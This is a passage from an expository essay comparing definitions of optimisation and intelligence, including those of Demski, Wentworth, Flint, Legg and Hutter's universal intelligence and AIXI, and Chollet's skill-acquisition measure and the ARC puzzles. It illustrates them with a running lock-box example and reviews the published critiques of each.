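Thermostats and plants are also controllers. A guided missile may use a simple model of its target's movement, but if it steers by a formula it isn't searching, so the 2019 definition excludes it. A chess program is a controller because every move it plays affects the rest of the game, but it uses selection to choose each move, comparing many candidates. Demski doubts that selection and control are sharply distinct, and suggests that they may be two ways of analysing a system.

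With the boxes, for example, trying codes is selection if the agent only cares about opening one, because a wrong code does no harm and leaves the other codes available. If the agent badly wants to avoid the alarm, every attempt matters, and the same box becomes a control problem.

John Wentworth distinguishes two kinds of search by where the candidates are. *Search-in-Territory vs Search-in-Map* (2021) gives the example of searching a pile for the heaviest rock that doesn't outweigh a reference weight. One can search the territory by comparing the rocks on a balance, one after another, and keeping the best so far, or search a map by weighing every rock, entering the weights in a spreadsheet and going through the list. Apart from where the search happens, the only difference is that the person using the spreadsheet must go back and find the right rock at the end.

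A map takes work to make, but people can make it before they know what they will need it for. The same spreadsheet can later identify the lightest rock, or a set of rocks with a given total weight. Wentworth sums up this advantage as "maps generalize". Searching the territory, however, needs fewer assumptions. It relies only on the balance, whereas a badly calibrated scale or a typing error can spoil the spreadsheet.

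One commenter replied that the map is useless if the task turns out to be finding the most beautiful rock, so its maker has to guess what information will matter. Another doubted the distinction itself, since a map is also a physical object and the two methods only store information in different places. That is true of the spreadsheet, but testing a code in a model still differs in practice from testing it on a lock, because a mistake in the model can't set off a real alarm.

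### Systems that return to a target

Alex Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, defines an optimising system as a physical system that tends to move from a wide range of starting configurations to a much smaller set of target configurations, and keeps doing so when disturbed. Builders together with their building site are an example, because if someone removes a wall overnight, the builders replace it the next day. The definition does not require search, and it applies to the whole system rather than separating an optimiser from the thing it optimises.

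Flint's computational example is a program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly improving an estimate. If someone overwrites the estimate while the program runs, the program still arrives at the same answer. Most programs would crash or give a wrong result after such a change. A satellite fails the test because it stays in its new orbit after a push. The bottle cap also fails because the water stays where it is but would not return if some of it escaped.

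The definition includes a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley. *Defining optimization* calls this "boring" optimisation, since people care about optimisation mostly when it is surprising or impressive. Flint treats the difference as one of degree. Adding a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom lets the system overcome a barrier that would stop the ball alone. He also asks whether a tiny change can give the system a new target. Changing a few memory cells could make the robot push the ball uphill, but no comparably small change would make the ball roll uphill by itself.

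The definitions lead to different conclusions about three familiar cases. Some entries below apply a definition to a case that the definition's author did not discuss.

| Definition | Evolution | Thermostat | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal search for an explicit objective (Hubinger and colleagues) | Optimiser by analogy | Not an optimiser | Optimiser only if it searches internally |
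| Selection or control (Demski) | Selection | Control | Either or both, depending on its task and workings |
| Territory or map (Wentworth) | Territory | Territory | Map, if it searches in an internal model |
| Return to a target (Flint) | Unclear, as there is no fixed target | Optimising system, together with the room | Not if it only classifies images in a single pass |

Evolution does not fit the 2019 definition neatly. Hubinger and colleagues describe it as selecting organisms for reproductive fitness, but that objective is not explicitly represented anywhere in nature. They present evolution as an analogy that would not survive intense scrutiny. *There are meaningful distinctions between evolution and other processes* starts from their definition and urges more caution in comparing evolution with AI development.

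### Search efficiency in living things

Robert Chis-Ciure and Michael Levin (2025), in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, return to Newell and Simon's idea that intelligence keeps search from exploding, and apply it to biological problem solving that does not rely on a brain. They define search efficiency as

K = log₁₀(average cost of a blind search / average cost of the organism's search).

The blind search is a random walk through the same space of possibilities, under the same physical constraints. Effort can be measured in time, energy or another quantity. K is 0 for an organism that does no better than chance, and each additional point means a tenfold reduction in effort.

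One of their examples is *Dictyostelium*, an amoeba that follows a chemical signal to food about ten cell lengths, or 100 micrometres, away. They estimate how long a random walk would take by dividing the square of the distance by the cell's diffusion coefficient, a measure of how quickly random movement carries it away from its starting point. This coefficient has been measured at 30 to 40 square micrometres per minute, so the walk would take between 10,000/40 = 250 and 10,000/30 ≈ 333 minutes, or 15,000 to 20,000 seconds. The amoeba takes about 100 seconds, which is 150 to 200 times faster than the random walk and gives a K between 2.18 and 2.30.

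Chis-Ciure and Levin acknowledge that K is only as good as the blind search used for comparison. This makes little difference for the amoeba, since another common formula halves the random walk's time and lowers K by only 0.3. Their flatworm example is much more sensitive. Flatworms exposed to barium chloride lose their heads and grow new ones that tolerate it. Chis-Ciure and Levin suppose that this requires the right change in ten of about 2,700 genes, and arrive at a K of about 21. If five genes were enough, the same calculation would give about 9. The result depends so heavily on the assumed number of genes that it is weak evidence of how intelligent the worm is.

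On the boxes, an agent that picks codes at random and may repeat them needs 1,024 tries on average. A system that opens the box on its first try has a K of log₁₀ 1,024, or about 3. The searcher scores 0.3 because it never tries the same code twice. K separates the searcher from the others, which the bit measure with a fixed default did not do. But if K counts only the attempts on the box, the table scores as well as the model learner on the 20 boxes it lists.

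### Which of the four systems search

The searcher tests codes on the real lock, so it searches in the territory. The table looks up a code and the policy learner computes one from the marks, so neither searches while opening a box. The search happened earlier, when someone found the table's 20 codes and when training adjusted the policy learner's parameters.

The model learner could test codes in its model until one opens the imagined lock, which would take 512.5 imagined tries on average and a single real one. Or it could reason backwards from the mechanism to the code, much as the algebra program isolates X. It is an optimiser in Hubinger and colleagues' sense if it tests codes against an explicit goal, but not if it derives the code directly. If it began by testing codes and learned with practice to derive them, it would stop being an optimiser but become more intelligent by Newell and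 Simon's standard, because it would make better use of the problem's structure.

Needing little search can't be enough for intelligence, though, because the table would then be as intelligent as the model learner on its 20 boxes. Newell and Simon can reply that intelligence means extracting and using information about a problem's structure, and the table contains only answers. The test then becomes what a system has learned rather than how much it searches.

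Now suppose someone secretly alters the mechanism so that every box has a new opening code. The searcher still opens each box in 512.5 tries on average. The other three enter the old codes and fail, so the searcher is now the most robust of the four in Flint's sense. Newell and Simon expected this kind of reversal, since they held that a system goes straight to its goal while it knows enough and faces a long search when its knowledge runs out. The model learner loses nothing by giving up search if it can notice a wrong prediction and start trying codes again. The table can't fall back on search, and it has no code to try on a box it doesn't list.

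## Intelligence as success across many environments

Which of the four systems opens the most boxes depends on whether the mechanism stays the same, so a test on one supply of boxes can't settle which is the most intelligent. Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, proves a more general result. In any single environment without randomness, however cleverly designed, an agent that ignores everything it observes could earn exactly the same reward as any other agent, even the best one, by repeating that agent's actions in the same order.

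Legg and Hutter avoid this problem by adding up an agent's success over every environment that a computer could simulate. They call the total the agent's universal intelligence.

### The formula

The universal intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over all environments μ in a set E, V(π, μ) is the total reward that π can expect to earn in μ, and K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ.

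Legg and Hutter use rewards because some machines, like dogs, can't understand a goal explained in words. Building the goal into the agent would limit it to that one goal. In their framework, the agent always pursues reward, but what earns reward differs between environments, so the agent has to learn it in each one. An agent that can't learn does well only where its fixed routine happens to earn reward.

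The total also depends on how much later rewards count. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per round, while another spends 80 rounds exploring, at an average of 0.2, and then earns 1.0 per round. After 100 rounds the first leads by about 90 to 36, but after 1,000 rounds the second leads by 936 to about 900. To avoid choosing a discount rate for future rewards, Legg and Hutter admit only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, so each environment has its own balance of early and late rewards.

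The environments must also be computable, which means that a program can calculate the probability of each next observation and reward. They can still involve chance, since a program can calculate the probabilities of fair coin tosses without being able to predict the outcomes. Legg and Hutter know of no physical law that this requirement rules out.

Infinitely many environments can't all have the same weight, so Legg and Hutter's formula halves an environment's weight for each extra bit of complexity. They justify this by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. For example, most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, but then gives 58. The four numbers alone can't rule it out, and intelligence tests mark 10 as correct because it follows from the simpler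 rule. Under these weights, agents that prefer simpler hypotheses do better on average.

Complexity here is not the same as difficulty. An intricate environment that pays the full reward whatever the agent does is complex but easy.

The formula ranks some simple agents much as one would expect. An agent that acts at random scores low. Deep Blue also scores very low, because it earns a high reward only in chess, and chess is complex enough to have a small weight. Legg and Hutter compare it with a basic learner that records which action has earned the most reward after each observation and repeats that action 90% of the time. The learner would play chess very badly but outscores Deep Blue, since it can exploit simple patterns in a vast number of environments. It does better still if it remembers two steps instead of one, or plans two steps ahead. In one example, an agent can rest at the bottom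 of a playground slide for a small reward or climb up for none. Sliding down then gives sixteen times the reward that resting would, but an agent that considers only its next reward climbs only by chance.

### AIXI

AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, has the highest possible score. It treats every computable environment μ as a hypothesis about which environment it is in, and gives each hypothesis an initial weight of 2^(−K(μ)). As observations arrive, it drops the hypotheses they contradict and reweights the others. It then considers every possible sequence of future actions and observations, and takes the action with the highest expected reward across the remaining hypotheses. Its initial weights are the same as the weights in the formula for Υ, so AIXI maximises Υ by maximising its expected reward.

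AIXI therefore combines exhaustive search with ideal generalisation. It examines every plan, and it learns from experience by preferring simple explanations. No computer can run it, because K is uncomputable and calculating expected rewards would be unmanageable anyway. Instead, it marks the top of the scale. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, including Legg and Hutter, 2026) still uses it this way, describing a continuum of machine intelligence that passes through human-level AI and superintelligence and ends in "Universal AI". *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends AIXI to other utility functions, so the theory doesn't strictly need rewards.

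### The weight of simple environments

Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 2, 3 and 5 bits. Agent A earns the full reward of 1 in the simplest environment and nothing in the other two, while agent B earns nothing in the simplest and 1 in each of the others.

| | 2 bits | 3 bits | 5 bits | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/32 | |
| Reward of agent A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
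| Reward of agent B | 0 | 1 | 1 | about 0.156 |

B succeeds in twice as many environments as A, including the most complex, but scores lower. Alexander objects that the full measure has the same bias. He says that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on its results in environments of 100 bits or less.

This is partly right, because all the weights together add up to at most 1, so beyond some level of complexity the remaining environments can hardly affect the score. But the figure of 100 bits only illustrates where that level might be. Each extra bit halves the weight of a single environment but can nearly double the number of environments, so complex environments may matter a good deal as a group. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, generated 200,000 environments from random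 programs. Almost 40% of the programs had ten symbols or fewer, but a substantial share had 20 or more.

Legg and Hutter would also say that an agent unable to exploit the simplest patterns is not generally intelligent. That is a good answer for Deep Blue, but a less convincing one for B, which has mastered two environments out of three.

Alexander's alternative treats environments as voters, each voting for whichever of two agents earns more reward in it, regardless of the margin. With finitely many voters, Arrow's impossibility theorem implies that any voting rule meeting two mild conditions makes one voter a dictator, so a single environment would decide everything. With infinitely many voters, a free ultrafilter avoids this. It is a mathematical object that specifies which sets of environments form a winning bloc. No finite set is a winning bloc, so if each environment has one vote, all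 the environments of up to 100 bits together have no effect on the result. The method is also purely theoretical, because logicians have proved that nobody can give a concrete example of a free ultrafilter.

### Tests that approximate the measure

Since K is not computable, nobody can calculate an agent's universal intelligence exactly. Legg and Hutter reply that a definition does not also have to be a test. For example, mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no significant regularity, although no finite series of checks can confirm that a sequence is random. For practical tests, Legg and Hutter suggest replacing K with a measure that also counts a program's running time, such as Leonid Levin's Kt, which is computable.

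José Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado had already used Kt in their C-test of 1998. The test asks for the next letter in sequences such as a, d, g, j (the answer is m), and harder sequences have a higher Kt. People's results were plausible. Legg and Hutter object that test-takers only predict and never have to act or explore.

Legg and Veness built an interactive test whose environments were random programs in BF, a language with only eight symbols. Short programs come up more often by chance, so the sampling gave them more weight. The test software discarded any program that ran too long, because no procedure can always determine whether a program will stop. A random bit determined whether all the rewards were reversed, so an agent acting at random scored zero on average. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a similar convention for the theoretical measure,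 with weights chosen so that a random agent scores 1/2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Legg and Veness tested a random agent, a very simple learner, three versions of a standard learning algorithm called Q-learning, and MC-AIXI, a program that approximates AIXI. Over 100,000 rounds per environment, the agents ranked in the order the researchers had expected, with MC-AIXI first. In shorter runs MC-AIXI lost this lead, apparently because its more complex world model takes longer to learn. Letting it search more before each decision consistently raised its score.

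Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe proposed an "anytime" test in 2010. An examiner can stop it at any moment and get an estimate of intelligence, which improves the longer the test runs. Researchers wanted such tests partly because ordinary IQ tests don't work for machines. *Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests* (2011) describes how Sanghi and Dowe wrote simple programs in 2003 that did about as well as people on IQ tests. But the new tests had problems too. In a related experiment using small environments with three, six or nine states, people did no better than basic Q-learning. Legg and Veness suspect that the random patterns in these environments suited algorithms better than people, in which case the result reflects the choice of environments more than human intelligence.

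### The choice of reference machine

Changing the reference computer changes K by at most a constant, but the formula has K in an exponent, so a difference of ten bits changes a weight by a factor of 1,024. If another computer assigned 5, 3 and 2 bits to the three environments above, instead of 2, 3 and 5, A would score about 0.03 and B 0.375, which would reverse their ranking.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that the choice of weights can almost entirely determine an agent's score. They show that one can give 99.9% of the total weight to an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to zero reward for ever and any other first action leads to full reward for ever. AIXI then scores at most 0.001, and every agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999. Similarly, for any computable policy, including doing nothing, there is a reference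 machine that gives that policy a nearly perfect score.

A bad reference machine can also ruin AIXI's own behaviour. Leike and Hutter construct a "dogmatic" prior, under which AIXI believes that departing from a certain policy will very likely end all reward for ever. While AIXI follows the policy, it sees nothing that could refute this belief, so it departs only if it expects almost no reward from continuing. If the policy predicts one binary digit in three correctly, AIXI will do the same, which is worse than guessing at random. More exploration helps, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its probability and acts as if it were true. This improves the agent, but the measure of intelligence still depends just as much on the reference machine.

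Nobody has found a reference machine that is clearly the natural choice. Requiring it to be simple doesn't help much, because simplicity itself depends on the machine used to measure it. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is only a relative theory of intelligence.

Their machines are contrived, and Legg and Hutter expected ordinary choices to make little difference for very capable agents. Legg and Veness found some support for this, as their results stayed much the same when they changed the number of symbols on BF's tape or swapped the order of rewards and observations. But these are small variations on one machine. Legg and Veness point out that a machine resembling a logic programming language would favour logical puzzles, while one with three-dimensional space and elementary physics would be closer to the real world. Choosing between such machines therefore means deciding which abilities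 count most.

### The appeal to Occam's razor

In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, the economists Dominitz and Manski (2025) welcome a definition that relates intelligence to decisions in many environments, but they reject giving simpler environments more weight. They consider "simplicity" a vague word that people interpret very differently, and they know of no serious reason to believe that simpler environments are more likely, since simple and complex things coexist throughout nature. Machine learning has good arguments for preferring simple hypotheses, but they say these concern saving computation and predicting reliably, and don't assume that the truth is simple.

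Kolmogorov complexity defines "simplicity" exactly, but only after someone has chosen a reference machine. The second criticism is harder to answer. Some decline in the weights is unavoidable, because only finitely many environments have programs of any given length and the total has to stay finite. But the weight doesn't have to halve with every bit, and a 2-bit environment doesn't have to count more than a 5-bit one.

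Without weights, decision theorists can still discard an option if another does at least as well in every possible case and better in some. Leike and Hutter prove that this rule never eliminates an agent in this setting, because wherever two agents first choose different actions, some environment gives full reward for one choice and none for the other. Any ranking of agents therefore rests on an assumption about which environments matter. Similarly, the "no free lunch" theorems show that no method is better than any other on average if all problems count equally. Legg and Hutter's measure avoids this result only because its weights are unequal. Dominitz and Manski are right that nobody has established these particular weights, but a critic who wants to rank agents will need other weights.

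### Free computation and free knowledge

The formula doesn't penalise an agent for how much computation it uses. Legg and Hutter think that including a resource limit in the definition would be superfluous if such limits are a basic fact of reality, and wrong if they are not. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we wouldn't call it more intelligent just because its brain was smaller. They regard efficiency as an important aim for engineers but not as part of intelligence. An agent that needs more experience to learn does score lower, because it misses rewards in the meantime.

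Legg and Hutter's measure doesn't penalise built-in knowledge either. Leike and Hutter show that, when distant rewards count for little, a table of AIXI's first moves can score arbitrarily close to AIXI. The philosopher Ned Block had imagined a similar machine, which converses by looking up every reply, as an example of intelligent behaviour without intelligence. Legg and Hutter accept this consequence of their definition and say that they don't care how a system achieves such wide success.

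No one could build the lookup table for a wide range of environments. Even with only two possible observations per step, a table covering 100 steps would need about 10³⁰ entries, so a system of realistic size has to find patterns instead. But this defence fails for a short test whose contents the developer knows in advance, and Chollet's criticism of measuring skill applies to such tests.

### Separating generality from capability

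Universal intelligence combines how much an agent can do and how evenly it does it in one number. Another approach separates the two by arranging tasks by difficulty. Let ψ(h) be the share of tasks of difficulty h that an agent solves. Its capability is the area under this curve,

Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh,

and its generality is 1/S, where S is the spread:

S = √(2 ∫ h ψ(h) dh − Ψ²).

The spread is zero if the agent solves everything up to some difficulty and nothing beyond it. It grows as the agent fails easier tasks while solving harder ones. On a scale of difficulty from 0 to 10, the following three agents have the same capability:

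| What the agent solves | Capability | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task up to difficulty 5, none above | 5 | 0 | infinite |
| Half of the tasks at every difficulty | 5 | 5 | 0.2 |
| No task up to difficulty 5, every one above | 5 | 7.07 | 0.14 |

High generality alone does not show high capability, since an agent that solves all the very easiest tasks and nothing else also has infinite generality. Measuring the two separately helps identify specialists. On letter-series puzzles, two programs built around arithmetic progressions had high capability but lower generality than most of the people tested. They solved some hard series but failed easier ones with a different pattern.

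Every level of difficulty counts equally here, so easy tasks don't dominate as simple environments do in Legg and Hutter's formula. Someone still has to choose the tasks and decide how to measure their difficulty. For example, classifiers tested on a standard dataset of flowers had quite different profiles under two measures of difficulty.

### What the formula rewards in the box example

Suppose an environment presents a box that is not in the table and gives a reward of 1 if the agent opens it within ten tries. The searcher's expected reward is 10/1,024, or about 0.01. The table gets 0, and the policy learner and the model learner both get 1. A table with the codes of all boxes would also get 1, because the formula does not depend on how an agent got its knowledge.

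The environment's weight depends on the length of the shortest program that describes it. If the codes of 20 boxes followed no rule, listing them would add about 200 bits to the description and reduce the weight by a factor of 2²⁰⁰, or roughly 10⁶⁰. The formula therefore gives far more weight to a supply of boxes with a learnable mechanism than to one where only a list of codes would help.

Outside the boxes, all four systems score very little, as Deep Blue does outside chess. A more general searcher could try every action until one earns a reward, then repeat it. This works in so many simple environments that the searcher would probably outscore the model learner, which knows one mechanism perfectly. To overtake the searcher, the model learner would have to apply its learning method to other environments too. If a mechanism takes 100 bits to describe and each box's code provides ten bits,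 the codes of about ten boxes contain enough information to identify the mechanism. An agent that could learn any such mechanism this quickly would soon open each new box on the first attempt, while the general searcher would have to start again every time the code changed.

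## Intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills

A table that lists the code of every box gets full credit under Legg and Hutter's formula, and Chollet wanted a definition under which it would score badly. He defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it learns new skills, given what it already knew, how much experience it had and how far the test differs from its training. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs his tests, shortens this in *ARC-AGI Series* to the question "how quickly can you learn new skills?"

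### How developers buy skill

Chollet argues that skill is a poor guide to intelligence, using the example of a very simple learning program. During training, the program stores every situation it encounters together with the right action. In a new situation, it finds the most similar stored one and repeats that action. This works only for situations close to the stored ones, and extra data never makes the program better at handling unfamiliar ones. Yet it can master any video game for which its developers can generate unlimited training data, because with enough stored situations every new one is close to an old one. Its skill at the game is therefore almost no evidence of how well it would handle anything else.

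Chollet thought that the deep learning systems of 2019 worked in much the same way. One of his examples is OpenAI Five, which beat top human players at the video game Dota 2 after 45,000 years' worth of play. Within days of its public release, non-champion players found strategies that reliably beat it. It also played only a restricted version of the game, with 16 of the more than 100 characters.

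Developers can also put the knowledge in by hand. In the 1960s, a program called ANALOGY solved geometric puzzles like those in intelligence tests, using a method its developer had worked out and programmed into it. Chollet says the developer solves the test in such cases. The program records the developer's method and is not itself intelligent.

If intelligence is the ability to acquire skills, mastering a single skill can't prove that a machine is intelligent, unless that skill is learning a broad range of new tasks. Some historians of AI complain that critics keep changing their standard, since whenever a machine masters something difficult, someone says that it isn't really thinking. Chollet replies that this complaint confuses intelligence with the skills it produces.

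### Levels of generalisation

The boxes can illustrate each of Chollet's four levels of generalisation.

| Level | What the system can handle | Example with the boxes |
|---|---|---|
| None | Cases that involve no uncertainty | The table opens a box it lists |
| Local | New cases of a familiar task | The policy learner opens a new box with the same mechanism |
| Broad | Unforeseen situations across a wide category of related tasks | A system opens locks of a kind its developers never considered |
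| Extreme | Entirely new tasks that have only abstract features in common with earlier ones | A system goes from opening boxes to repairing clocks |

Chollet classes machine learning up to 2019 as local generalisation. Testing a game-playing AI on new levels of the same game still tests only local generalisation, since its developers know how the levels vary. To test broad generalisation, he suggests measuring how much practice an AI that has learned Dota 2 needs to learn other games of the same genre. The developers must not know in advance which games these will be. He reserves the word "intelligence" for extreme generalisation, which in 2019 only humans and possibly some other species had reached.

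### The learning system and its skill programs

Chollet's mathematics separates the system that learns from the programs it produces. At each step of training, a task presents a situation and the system's current "skill program" responds. A scoring function rates the response and returns feedback, which the system uses to update itself and write a new skill program. When training ends, the last skill program goes through the evaluation without the system, and its average score there is its skill.

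When a neural network learns to play a game, Chollet's framework treats the training algorithm as the intelligent system and the finished network as the skill program, and attributes intelligence only to the algorithm. Chollet separates the two strictly for measurement. People keep learning while they take a test, so the framework would count a real exam as a period of training without feedback.

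### The formula

The measure applies to a chosen set of tasks, called the scope. Each task T has a threshold θ_T, the skill level at which a program counts as solving it, and a value ω_T, which expresses how much the evaluators care about the task. A curriculum C is the sequence of situations, responses and feedback in the system's training, and p(C) is its probability.

The remaining quantities compare the lengths of programs. K(x | y) is the length of the shortest program that produces x when it receives y as input. Let S be the shortest skill program that solves the task, R the shortest program that would have responded perfectly throughout training, and A the system before training. The generalisation difficulty GD and the priors P are

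GD = K(S | R, A) / K(S)

P = (K(S) − K(S | A)) / K(S).

GD is the share of the solution that is still missing given both the untrained system and the simplest program that fits the training. (Chollet describes it as the share that the training "explains", but his formula gives the unexplained share.) P is the share of the solution that the untrained system already contains. Irrelevant knowledge hardly counts, so a huge database about plants would add almost nothing to a system's priors about chess.

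Experience, E, is the relevant new information that the system receives in training. If A_t is the system at step t and d_t the data it gets at that step, then

E = Σ_t (K(S | A_t) − K(S | A_t, d_t)) / K(S).

Suppose a fast learner extracts everything it needs from the first ten steps of a curriculum. The other 90 steps add nothing to its experience, whereas all 100 count for a slow learner that needs them. The intelligence of the system is then

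I = average over tasks T of [ ω_T × θ_T × Σ_C p(C) × GD / (P + E) ],

where the sum includes only curricula after which the system solves the task. A system that learns a task only half the time therefore gets only about half the credit for it.

Without the values and probabilities, a system's score on a task is the task's difficulty divided by the sum of the system's priors and experience. On a task with a difficulty of 0.5, a system with priors of 0.1 and experience of 0.15 scores 0.5 / (0.1 + 0.15) = 2, and a system with priors of 1 and no experience scores 0.5 / 1 = 0.5. Both solve the task, but the system with the higher score needed only a quarter as much information.

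The exact definitions restrict how far these numbers can vary. The difficulty depends on the untrained system A and, apart from small constants, cannot exceed 1 − P. A system with priors of 1 contains the whole solution from the start, so the task has no difficulty for it and its score is 0 rather than 0.5. A score of 2 is hard to reach because, barring lucky guesses, a learner that ends up with the program S must have got all of it from its initial state or its training, so its priors and experience add up to at least 1. They can total 0.25 only if the system solves the task with some other program.

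Under this definition of difficulty, a task has zero difficulty if the simplest program that fits the training also works in the evaluation. A system that always chooses the simplest fit can therefore succeed only at tasks that earn it no credit. This is nearly the reverse of Legg and Hutter's theory, in which agents do well by preferring simple hypotheses.

Chollet argues that preparing for an uncertain future takes information that was not needed in the past. In his example, a program learns labels for points on a line. The point −0.75 is labelled False and 0.15 is labelled True, so one of the shortest rules that fit is "True if above zero". This rule fails if −0.1 turns out to be True, while a longer program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right. If −0.1 turns out to be False, the simple rule is right and the longer program is wrong. The example shows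 that the simplest fit can fail, but not how often.

### The table and the two learners

The table contains the codes of its 20 boxes before any training, so its priors for them are 1 and their difficulty is 0. It therefore scores nothing for opening them, although it scored 10 bits for each under the bit measure. It also scores nothing for the other boxes, because it cannot open them.

The policy learner and the model learner have both finished training, so they are what Chollet calls skill programs. His measure of intelligence applies to the training procedures that produced them. If both procedures started with equally little knowledge of locks and reached the same skill at opening new boxes, the procedure that needed less experience is more intelligent. That could be the procedure that produced the policy learner. The model learner's greater knowledge of the lock makes no difference unless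 the scope includes tasks that require it.

The formula might even give both procedures a score of zero. Suppose again that the mechanism takes 100 bits to describe, and that training used 20 boxes. A list of their codes takes about 200 bits, so the shortest program that opens them is a description of the mechanism. That program also opens every new box, so the difficulty is zero. With only five training boxes, a list of codes would be shorter, at about 50 bits. The list wouldn't open new boxes, so opening those would require generalisation.

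Chollet also defines the difficulty of going from one task to another as the share of the second task's solution that is still missing once the first solution is known. For a new lock that shares nothing with the old one, this share is close to 1. An examiner could therefore let both procedures learn the old lock, switch to the new one, and count how many boxes each procedure needs to learn it.

### The ARC puzzles

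Nobody can calculate the formula, so Chollet designed a test based on the same ideas, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), now known as ARC-AGI-1. It has 1,000 puzzles, 400 for practice and 600 for evaluation. He kept 200 of the evaluation puzzles secret.

Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, 3.3 on average. A single hidden rule turns the input grid in each pair into the output grid. The test-taker has to work out the rule, apply it to a new input and construct the output from scratch, including its height and width. Grids can be up to 30 by 30 cells, with ten possible colours, and one wrong cell makes the answer wrong. Chollet originally allowed three attempts, but *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) gives the number as two. The rules include completing a symmetrical pattern, moving a red object until it touches a blue one, finding the most common shape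 and extending a diagonal line that bounces off obstacles.

These features correspond to the terms of the formula. The small number of examples limits experience. Every puzzle has its own rule, and the secret set keeps developers from preparing for particular puzzles. Chollet wrote most of the puzzles by hand because a developer who figured out how a puzzle-generating program worked could solve everything it produced.

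To control priors, he lists the knowledge that the puzzles assume. The list comes from a theory in developmental psychology about "core knowledge", which humans have from birth or acquire very early. It has four parts:

- objects hold together, persist and affect one another by contact;
- some objects are agents that pursue goals;
- small numbers can be counted, compared, added and subtracted;
- space has basic geometry, such as symmetry, rotation, and inside and outside.

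The puzzles use no language, no learned symbols such as arrows, and no quantities above about ten. Two people who tried the secret puzzles scored 97% and 98%, and between them solved every one. The ARC Prize Foundation has since released harder versions. The best entries in its 2026 competition scored 91.25% on ARC-AGI-2 and 72.56% on the interactive ARC-AGI-3, as Faisal reports in *ARC Prize 2026* (2026).

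Chollet expected that a program able to solve ARC as well as people do could learn a wide range of human tasks from a few demonstrations. He called this highly speculative and admitted that nobody had established whether ARC scores predict performance at anything else. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that such a test may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle rather than general intelligence. This is a serious objection to using ARC scores to measure intelligence, but it does not undermine the definition, which could be applied to quite different tasks.

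### Gurevich on the mathematics

Gurevich (2024) points out in *On a measure of intelligence* that Chollet proves no theorems about his definition. The lack of theorems counts against the definition by Carnap's criterion of fruitfulness, which judges a concept by whether it leads to general laws or theorems. Legg and Hutter's formula has at least led to proofs about AIXI and about the formula's own weaknesses.

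Gurevich also calls the formalism "not even sound in a sense". Switching to another reference computer changes K by at most a constant, but Chollet's quantities are ratios, and adding the same constant to both parts of a ratio can change it completely. Suppose that K(S | R) is 1 bit and K(S) is 100 bits, so the difficulty is 1/100. On a computer that makes every program a million bits longer, it becomes

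1,000,001 / 1,000,100 ≈ 1.

The same task has gone from almost no difficulty to almost the maximum.

Gurevich's second computer is extremely wasteful, as if every program had to begin with a million meaningless digits. The constant is smaller for more ordinary computers, and it matters less when solutions are long. If the shortest solution has a million bits and 10,000 are missing, adding 1,000 bits to both figures raises the difficulty only from 1% to about 1.1%. But a grid puzzle may need only a short program, and then the choice of computer can change the difficulty a lot.

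Gurevich accepts that one could in principle agree on a single, carefully chosen programming language, but he adds that K would still be uncomputable, and that no computable function even stays within a fixed distance of it. These objections weaken Chollet's formula much more than the idea behind it. Gurevich doesn't think Chollet's approach depends on this mathematics, which can serve as inspiration rather than as a literal method of measurement. He finds it hard to deny that learning skills efficiently is a sign of intelligence, though he doubts that intelligence is nothing more than that.

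Gurevich also asked the computer scientist Leslie Valiant about the definition. Valiant replied that anyone who proposes a model of intelligence should explain which real-world phenomenon it captures, and that no model is likely to fit such a broad everyday concept. Chollet wants a definition that is useful for research on flexible AI. He does not claim that his is the one true definition, and he accepts that others may suit other purposes.

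### Chen on learning rates and assumptions

Chen objects that "learning efficiency" implies that learning happens at a constant rate. One student might learn very quickly at first but slow down after mastering 90% of the material, while another starts slowly but learns faster than the first from that point on. It is unclear which of them is more intelligent.

Chollet compares learners at a fixed level of skill, so his formula contains the threshold θ_T. However, the choice of threshold can change which learner counts as more efficient. Suppose learner A reaches 90% after 10 hours and 99% after 100 hours, while learner B reaches these levels after 30 and 50 hours. A is three times as efficient as B if the threshold is 90%, but B is twice as efficient as A if it is 99%.

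Chen also argues that the definition conflicts with ordinary usage. Machines can memorise hundreds of thousands of items in a short time, which would make them far more intelligent than people. This example fails because memorising involves no generalisation and so does not count under the formula. Chen's other example is that children learn better than adults, so people would become less intelligent as they grow up. Chollet can answer that he deliberately measures what psychologists call fluid intelligence, the ability to deal with new problems, and leaves out crystallised intelligence, the knowledge and skills built up over a lifetime. But people usually have both in mind when they call someone intelligent, so the definition does depart from ordinary usage.

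Finally, Chen thinks that the definition assumes too much, including unlimited data and computing power. Chollet does not assume unlimited data. He warns against it, and his formula divides by experience, so a system that needs more experience scores lower. The complaint about computing power is fairer, because the formula does not penalise its use. A system could test billions of candidate programs on every example and score as well as one that found the answer immediately. Chollet acknowledges this and suggests adding terms for computation, time, energy or risk where they matter.

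### The difficulty of measuring priors

Dividing by priors requires measuring them, which Chollet concedes is generally impractical. He recommends comparing only systems with similar priors, so that the comparison depends on experience alone.

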